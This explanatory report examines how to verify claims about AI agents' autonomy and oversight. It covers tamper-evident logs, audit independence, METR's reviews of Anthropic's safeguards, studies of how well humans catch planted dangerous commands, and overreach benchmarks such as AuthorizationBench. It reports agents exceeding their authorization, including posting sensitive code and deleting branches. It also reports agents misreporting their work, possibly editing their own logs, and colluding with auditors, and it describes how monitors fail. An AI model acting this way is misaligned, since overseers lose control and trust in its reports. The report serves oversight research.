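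Individual records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification tools that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the tool stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Such a record can be authentic and still mislead anyone who takes it for the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the company left out and why.

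Unlinked sessions cause a different error. Suppose every dispute at the shop takes three sessions: the agent receives the complaint, a clerk works through it with the agent the next day, and the agent pays on the third day. If the log has no case numbers, two-thirds of these sessions will appear to have involved no person, even though a clerk worked on every dispute. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its business customers' agents.

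An agent's account of its own work is the weakest evidence in a log. The refund agent might write "photo checked, damage confirmed" without having opened the photo. An auditor can catch this if the harness records every tool call, because the log will contain no call that opened the file. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, argues that auditors should treat everything an agent outputs as untrusted, including its reasoning. He also wants companies to protect the systems that record and display this output as carefully as other critical security systems. Rein thinks current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. But an agent that can run code on the machine where its log is stored may be able to edit the log.

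People at the company can usually edit the log too. After a complaint about unsupervised refunds, a shop employee with administrator access could add "approved by clerk" to 40 old entries. An auditor might notice that the clerk was on holiday, or compare the log with records the shop does not control, such as the payment company's. The payment company can confirm the amounts and times of the refunds, but it probably has no record of who approved them.

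### Three ways to make records more trustworthy

Hash-chained logs make later changes visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. In a chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
- hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

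If somebody alters entry 2, hash 2 and every hash after it change. However, a shop that controls the whole log can recompute the chain from entry 2 onwards in seconds. The chain therefore protects against tampering by the shop only if an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. Once the auditor has hash 3, the shop can't produce an altered log that ends in that hash.

This proves that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that the software recorded everything. A shop that sends its hash at midnight can still rewrite the day's entries until then. Larger systems often arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, so an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes, without reading the other customers' data.

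A signature on a web request shows which system sent it. An agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The operator's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the website's address and the time. The website then checks the signature against the public key. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way.

A valid signature from ChatGPT Agent proves that the request came from a system with access to OpenAI's key and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. A shop's website can therefore distinguish the real agent from a program that only uses its name. But the signature does not show who chose the action. A user may have dictated each step, and requests sent while a user has taken over the agent's browser to log in presumably carry the same signature. The proof is even weaker if the agent's owner holds the key. If Moltbook had required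 signed posts, an owner could have typed a manifesto and signed it with the agent's key. A missing signature also proves little, since most agents do not sign anything.

Hardware attestation deals with the question of whether the company runs the code that the auditor inspected. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the harness starts in a protected part of a processor, the processor computes a hash of the software, called a measurement.
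2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the inspected code.
4. The harness creates its own key inside the protected area, and the processor's signed statement ties that key to the measurement. The harness then signs each log entry with it.

The auditor can then conclude that the inspected software produced the log entries and that nobody at the shop typed them in. Hash chains alone can't establish this, because the shop could invent entries before committing to them. Changing ALWAYS to NEVER will also change the measurement if the measurement includes the settings, but not if the harness reads the setting from a database after it starts.

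As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, attestation proves which code and configuration ran, but not that they behaved correctly. It also depends on the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. The refund agent's model would probably run on another company's computers, which the shop's attestation does not cover. Cryptographic methods that could prove which model produced an answer are not yet practical for the largest models.

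### Human help that leaves no record

None of these methods can rule out human help, because each verifies only a record or the software that made it. Suppose the refund agent has a tool called "assess damage", which sends the customer's photo to an outside service and receives a verdict. At that service, contractors look at each photo and click "damaged" or "not damaged". The shop's attested harness did call the tool, the request carried a valid signature, and the hash chain is intact. Every log entry is true, but a contractor made the decision on which the refund depends. Presto's first system worked similarly, with software on either side of a person who entered the order.

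People can also help the agent before or after the recorded work. A clerk might remove hard cases from the queue before they reach the agent, or correct wrong refunds later through the payment company's website. To find such work, an auditor has to look beyond the agent's software to contracts, invoices, staff rotas and the accounts people use to log in to the shop's other systems. Response times can also be a clue, since a service that takes 30 seconds per photo and slows down at lunchtime probably uses human workers.

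Hidden labour is easier to find when there is more of it. If a person spends 30 seconds on each photo, 10,000 photos a day take about 83 hours of work, or ten people on full shifts, who would be hard to leave out of a company's accounts. A hundred photos take 50 minutes, which one employee could fit in between other jobs. An auditor can therefore rule out dependence on hidden workers at a large service much more confidently than any help from a clerk at a small shop.

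### How independent is the audit?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades how far a reader can rely on an audit of an agent. It gives each audit three scores from 0 to 3, and the lowest is the overall grade.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and safeguards | The agent, which wrote its own account |
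| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The company or its provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after the company has committed to the records, but it could invent them beforehand |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components | Only someone who can break the attestation hardware |

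The middle score matters because auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves. If a sentence hidden in a supplier's message tricks the audited agent, it will probably also trick an auditing agent built on the same model. Using more auditing agents helps surprisingly little. If *n* reviewers make mistakes with a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

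Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculated how well different audits would catch four kinds of fault in an agent that checks invoices: hidden instructions, duplicate invoices, a log that an operator rewrites, and secret coordination between the audited and auditing agents. In their model, an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs catches and reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed, and detects none of the other two kinds. An outside firm with better records but the same model family reaches 8.9% on the kinds of fault it catches least often. An internal team with an unrelated model and attested records reaches at least 51.6% on all four kinds.

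These figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody has tested the protocol on a working agent. The 5.9% is a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault, multiplied by a 60% chance that the team reports it. Both follow from the researchers' assumptions, and other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors would find themselves. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages. It suggests that hiring an outside firm may achieve little if the firm uses the same AI model as the agent it audits. Undisclosed human work is not among the four faults, so even an audit with the top grade could miss it.

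Security certificates would score poorly on this scale as evidence about autonomy. For a SOC 2 report, a company pays an accounting firm to examine its controls over customers' data. The company describes its own system and chooses which services the report covers. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. The evidence is often the company's own logs and screenshots, which would limit the grade to 1. Delve's clients had such audits, and the dispute over Delve's reports is about whether anyone collected real evidence.

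A Type 2 report can still help with the problem of the changed setting. If it covers the refund agent, the accountants may have checked that nobody can alter the live software without a second person's approval. They would not normally count how many refunds the clerk read. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers these bodies' impartiality but not whether they share a model with the audited system or whether somebody could have altered the evidence.

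### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an example of an outsider checking claimed safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Part of the argument concerns controls on the agents Anthropic uses internally. Automated systems check transcripts after the agents have acted, and sandboxes and other software block some actions.

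Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

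METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples in the internal version of the report. Anthropic left these examples out of the public version, so people who have only that version can't examine them.

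The criticism of the monitoring is probably the most reliable part of the review. A company has little reason to invent unflattering examples for its own internal report, whereas METR had to take the reassuring parts largely on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the monitoring, for instance by having an agent misbehave and seeing whether anybody noticed. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the evidence would probably score 0 or 1, because METR worked from Anthropic's account and could not check the underlying records.

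METR's independence is also disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it model access and tokens.

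In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. This is some evidence against Gyges's view that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. But it does not answer the point about authority, because METR could not enforce access if Anthropic withdrew its cooperation.

METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but can still redact confidential information.

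The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competing developers.

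Better access therefore gave METR more evidence, but the public could check less of it. In October, METR had seen only Anthropic's own report and could publish everything it wrote. In November, it had seen far more and could share its main conclusions freely, but had to withhold much of the basis for them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to accept without checking.

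## Does human oversight work as described?

Logs and settings can show that a clerk approved a refund, but not whether the clerk would have refused a bad one. In studies published in 2026, people approving agents' actions let many unwanted ones through. There is much less evidence about people who watch an agent and step in when something goes wrong.

### What a company has to specify

"A human oversees every refund" is too vague to test. A testable claim says who watches, what they see, how long they have, what they can change and how often they change it. The online shop's version might look like this:

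| Part of the claim | What the shop could state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A clerk trained on the returns policy | Staff rota and training records |
| What they see | The order, the customer's photo, the amount and the rule the agent applied | Open the approval screen |
| How long they have | At least a minute for each refund | Refunds per shift, and the time between display and click |
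| What they can change | They can alter the amount, refuse it or take over, all before payment | Try each on a test case |
| How often they do | They edit 3% of refunds and refuse 2% | Count the logged decisions |

Simple arithmetic can disprove some claims of careful review. A clerk who handles 200 refunds an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, proposes similar evidence for banks, along with a record of whether the screen shows what an action will affect and a quality check on a sample of reviews. For agents that ask for help only when they are stuck, it proposes measuring whether the agent asked at the right moment, how long the person took to get control of the situation, and what the agent did in the meantime.

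Staufer and colleagues found that only five of the 30 agents in their index offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions as they happen. For many enterprise agents, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

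The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. If only five requests were dangerous, the perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% and look less attentive.

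Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how well they spot danger either.

Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

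This is strong evidence that a prompt can fail as a safeguard, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to other settings. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a company's live systems. Fatigue is a likely cause of the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

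Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default. In this mode, a second AI system reviews actions in place of the user. That system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In a blog post, Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions does not work, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review those changes themselves.

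Automated review can make an agent safer while reducing human oversight, so a company needs to say whether software or a person does the reviewing. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that only about 7% of chats in its own automated-review mode interrupt the user at all. A company using such a mode could truthfully say that software checks risky actions, but it would mislead customers by implying that a person does.

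### Do rules written in advance work better?

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other arrangements in an August 2026 experiment. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

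One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, which included all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | AI review first | Own rules |
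|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% by "never" rules, plus any refused at a prompt |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the third group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything. It was about 15 points lower than the AI-review group's rate, but that gap was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

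The rules failed mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private data, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a safeguard works.

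Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task did not call for it, but a user may welcome an unrequested offer of $12 travel insurance. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Approving access to private messages is harder to defend, yet 17 of the 23 participants in the rules group who were asked about it approved it. However, the messages and money were imaginary, and people might guard their own more carefully.

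The design also limits how far the results apply to rules in general. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The four broad categories may be too crude. Participants might have found it easier to commit to a rule that let the assistant message a roommate but not post in public.

### What software practitioners say they do

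People who use agents at work report both taking care and taking shortcuts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third of respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that when something was due in three hours, they would read nothing and test that the result worked before shipping it.

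However, about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, practitioners may catch dangerous commands more often in their own work than Anthropic's testers did.

Monitoring varied just as much. While an agent was working, 69.2% would interrupt, redirect or stop it, and 52.3% checked the result at the end. But 40.2% sometimes let it run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% had skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Giving people more information may therefore not improve oversight unless the software makes the important actions easy to find.

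These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that respondents understated how careless they had become. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. They also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may click "allow" out of fatigue rather than trust.

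### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, users also get less practice and gradually lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. Careless approvals could then teach agents to produce plans that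 are easy to accept, which would make users even more careless.

The evidence is strongest for short-term lapses of attention. Research on automation has documented them for decades, and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with them. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other settings. One study observed doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and another measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because the doctors' job was to spot abnormalities, but they were using AI to help them look, not supervising a system that acted by itself. Brain activity during essay writing is poor evidence of whether someone would notice a wrong refund.

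Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on agents comes largely from interviews with developers and personal accounts of boredom and distraction. They present the training loop as a possibility they have not observed. To show that supervision itself erodes skill, a study would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents. If the cause is lack of practice, a clerk who settled some refunds by hand every week might keep the skill while supervising the agent the rest of the time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work of this kind, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's.

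They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorize actions while a long plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Watching instead of approving

In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the weaknesses of approval, arguing that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human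 decisions at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

The planted-command study supports Anthropic's claim that constant approval works badly. The positive half of Anthropic's argument rests on the finding that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often, which is reasonable evidence that they had not simply stopped supervising it. The finding does not show whether they caught the errors that mattered, because Anthropic did not report how many serious errors the agent made or how many users stopped in time.

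Users who interrupt their agents equally often can differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose two users each interrupt nine turns in every 100, and each user's agent makes three serious errors. One user stops all three, while the other interrupts all nine times because the agent is slow and misses every error. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so watching may work less well in other fields.

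*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also points out that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. If the shop's agent settles a simple claim in 20 seconds, a clerk watching several claims at once will seldom react before the money leaves. Watching is better suited to slow work that someone can undo. For a large payment, approval beforehand gives a person a reliable chance to prevent the loss, while watching does not.

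The two sides disagree less about approval than their conclusions suggest. Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve approval for actions that need human judgement and let people review related actions together. They differ mainly on whether someone who has stepped back can still notice a problem and deal with it. Cutting prompts alone may not keep people alert. In Yan's experiment, the AI-review group saw ten prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more of the excessive actions, although 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

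### Measuring detection with planted errors

Companies can plant errors to test whether their reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of prohibited items into X-ray scans. When companies test reviewers of an AI agent this way, their software has to keep each planted action from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

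Suppose the shop's clerk reviews 2,000 real refunds in a month, and the shop hides 50 wrong ones among them. Some show a photo of a different kettle, some are for orders the shop has already refunded, and some have an extra zero in the amount. The clerk refuses 35 of the 50 hidden refunds and 34 of the real ones. A senior colleague checks those 34 and finds that 14 were wrong and 20 were valid.

- Detection rate: 35 / 50 = 70%
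- Estimated wrong refunds among the real ones: 14 / 0.70 = 20
- Estimated wrong refunds that the clerk approved: 20 − 14 = 6
- Valid refunds refused: 20 / 1,980 = 1%
- Approval rate for real refunds: 1,966 / 2,000 = 98.3%

This clerk catches most errors despite an approval rate even higher than Claude Code's. Evaluating the clerk also requires the share of valid refunds refused, because a clerk who refused every refund would have a detection rate of 100%.

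With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 56% to 81%, so the clerk may have missed anywhere from 3 to 11 real errors. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the shop plants only crude mistakes, or so many that the clerk starts looking for them, the estimated detection rate will be too high. Someone other than the clerk's manager should therefore choose the errors, basing them on past complaints and including some that are hard to spot.

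The same method can test how well a clerk monitors the agent. The shop could have the agent start a series of wrong refunds in a simulated payment system, one every 20 seconds, and record when the clerk steps in. A clerk who takes two minutes has let about six through. This count is more informative than an interruption rate because it shows how many errors would have cost the shop money.

Staff should know that tests take place, though not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of good oversight. If a shop docked pay for missed errors, clerks might refuse too many valid claims. A better response to a low score is a break, retraining or a smaller queue. Repeating the test every few months, and comparing clerks who still settle refunds by hand with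 those who only supervise, would also show whether supervising erodes their skill.

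## Do agents keep to what they were authorized to do?

If reviewers miss many wrong actions, how often agents attempt them matters more. A list of an agent's permissions doesn't show this, because an agent that can delete files could still do so when a user asks it only to suggest deletions. That would be overreach, an action beyond the agent's authorization. Anthropic has recorded an example from real work, in which an agent deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction.

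Authorization can also depend on who is asking. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests company agents that have broader access than any single requester is entitled to. For example, an agent that can open every salary record may be allowed to show a manager only her own team's. In these tests, most violations occurred because agents opened sensitive information before finding out whether the requester was allowed to have it.

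### How AuthorizationBench judges a run

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often agents exceed their authorization when the software does not stop them. An AI model compares the record of each run with the task's contract. It checks separately whether the agent met at least one criterion for completing the job and whether the agent took at least one of the listed unauthorized actions.

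In one task, a user asked an agent to find out why some code would not compile and to consult a forum, but did not authorize it to post from their account. The agent published a forum reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. This run counts as completed because the fix was right and as overreach because of the post, whereas a test of coding skill would have recorded only the success.

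Zhang and colleagues built 44 tasks from cases of overreach documented in sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. They created 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The pressure might be a vague instruction or a forbidden shortcut. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure was malicious, such as a planted message telling the agent to do something unauthorized. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any unauthorized action it proposed, but never volunteered a warning.

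The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They tested each model in three harnesses, at both low and high reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before acting), for a total of 6,864 runs.

### What the runs showed

Agents exceeded their authorization in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%.

| | Stayed within authorization | Exceeded authorization | Share that exceeded it |
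|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 | 1,209 | 19.1% |
| Task not completed | 431 | 106 | 19.7% |

The two shares are almost the same, so a high completion rate is no evidence that an agent respects its limits.

Among the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, the share of runs in which agents exceeded their authorization ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Both extremes came from OpenAI's harness at high reasoning effort, the lowest with GPT-5.6 Sol and the highest with GLM 5.3. The harness also made a difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's harness but in about 14% in each of the other two.

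More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But between low and high effort, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both changes were statistically significant, but the test treated runs of the same task in different harnesses as independent, which can exaggerate significance.

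Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%) in 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure. In 91 other pairs, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that tests its agent only against attackers, or counts only harmful results, would miss much of the overreach.

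### Why 19.2% is not a rate for deployed agents

Zhang and colleagues' tests do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. Every test task derives from a case in which an agent had already gone too far, and each contains something that might lead another agent to do the same. Most requests to a refund agent are more routine. Nobody knows what proportion of requests contain such pressure. If one in 20 did, and the agent overreached in 19.2% of those and in no others, its overall rate would be about 1%. If half did, the rate would be 9.6%.

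The sandbox also lets agents take unauthorized actions, to test what they would do without technical barriers. A real payment system might refuse the refund, or a clerk might catch it. On the other hand, the judge checked only for the listed actions, so it could miss other kinds of overreach. Runs were also limited to about five minutes and 35 turns, and an agent that works for days has more opportunities to go wrong.

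The researchers repeated 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. In 24.3% of the 720 sets of three runs, the agent exceeded its authorization at least once. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of the sets would have included at least one case. Overreach therefore seems concentrated in particular pairings of agent and task, so a company could probably find much of it by testing each common type of job a few times.

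Other tests show that results depend strongly on test design. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt stated exactly what the user consented to. Removing only that statement raised its rate of overreach to 17.1% of runs. OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three other products. But in AuthorizationBench, OpenHands had a rate of 18.1%, close to those of the other two harnesses.

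*SNARE* (2026) reports overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. This closely matches AuthorizationBench's figure, but the match means little because SNARE's software deliberately gave more runs to the scenarios that most often triggered overreach.

Data from real use avoid this problem but have others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found overreach in 10.2% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Sometimes the agent treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only cases that had already gone wrong or been flagged, so they don't show how often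 agents overreach in ordinary work.

### Does asking the user first prevent overreach?

In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This is an association, because the agents decided when to ask. Some tasks may make the limits of the authorization easier to notice, which could lead an agent both to ask and to stay within those limits. The adjustment did not account for differences between tasks in the same subject area.

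The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. Agents asked the user something in 313 of the runs with overreach, but in 214 of these they asked only after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Asking early might therefore help more than the gap between 14.0% and 21.6% suggests. But comparing early questions with late ones would not reliably show how much asking early helps either, because an agent that overreaches in its first few steps has had little chance to ask beforehand.

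Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the runs to a harness that requires the agent to ask a question before it first changes anything. They would also need real users, because the simulated user always answered and never approved an unauthorized action, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many.

Agents may also stop to ask less often in practice than tests of their judgement suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A vendor that tests only whether its model recognises when to ask could greatly overstate how often its agent will ask.

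People don't always agree on an agent's limits. The three people who labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios were unanimous on only 79. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the user asked the agent to move a meeting in one scenario, and to review the calendar and report any conflicts in the other. For eight of the 12 narrower requests, most of the labellers still thought the agent should take the action. Some users may therefore welcome some of what a benchmark counts as overreach.

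Clearer instructions help agents keep to what they were authorized to do, but don't guarantee it. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, their decisions were at least 97% accurate. *SudoBench* used pairs of identical requests that an agent should grant in one case and refuse in the other, depending on who had authorized what. No model got both right in more than 16% of pairs without that information, while the best model got both right in about 70% of pairs with it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents in real software projects usually followed the instructions in project files but essentially never followed some of them.

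### Comparing authorization, permissions and use

A company that deploys an agent can measure overreach in its own work, which a benchmark cannot do. It needs to list what it has authorized, what the software permits and what the agent has done. For the online shop's refund agent, one month might look like this:

| Action | Authorization, from the manager's instructions | Permission, from the software settings | Use, from the log |
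|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Damaged goods, up to £50 | Any order, up to £500 | 1,800 refunds, 9 of them above £50 |
| Look up an order | Only the order in the request | Any order | 2,100 look-ups, 40 of them for unrelated orders |
| Close a customer's account | Only suggest it to staff | Can close any account | 2 accounts closed |
| Issue a discount code | None | Can issue any code | Never used |

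Comparing what the agent did with what it was authorized to do shows that it overstepped in nine refunds, 40 look-ups and two account closures. Comparing what its permissions allow with what it was authorized to do shows where it could overstep further. The shop can prevent some of this by lowering the payment limit to £50 and removing the agent's ability to close accounts or issue codes.

Other limits are harder to put into software. The payment system can check an amount, but not whether a kettle is broken. Suppose staff look at the photos for 200 randomly chosen refunds of £50 or less and find four for undamaged goods, which they could not have identified from the log alone. At that 2% rate, about 36 of the month's 1,791 refunds of that size would be for undamaged goods, four times the number of refunds that broke the £50 limit.

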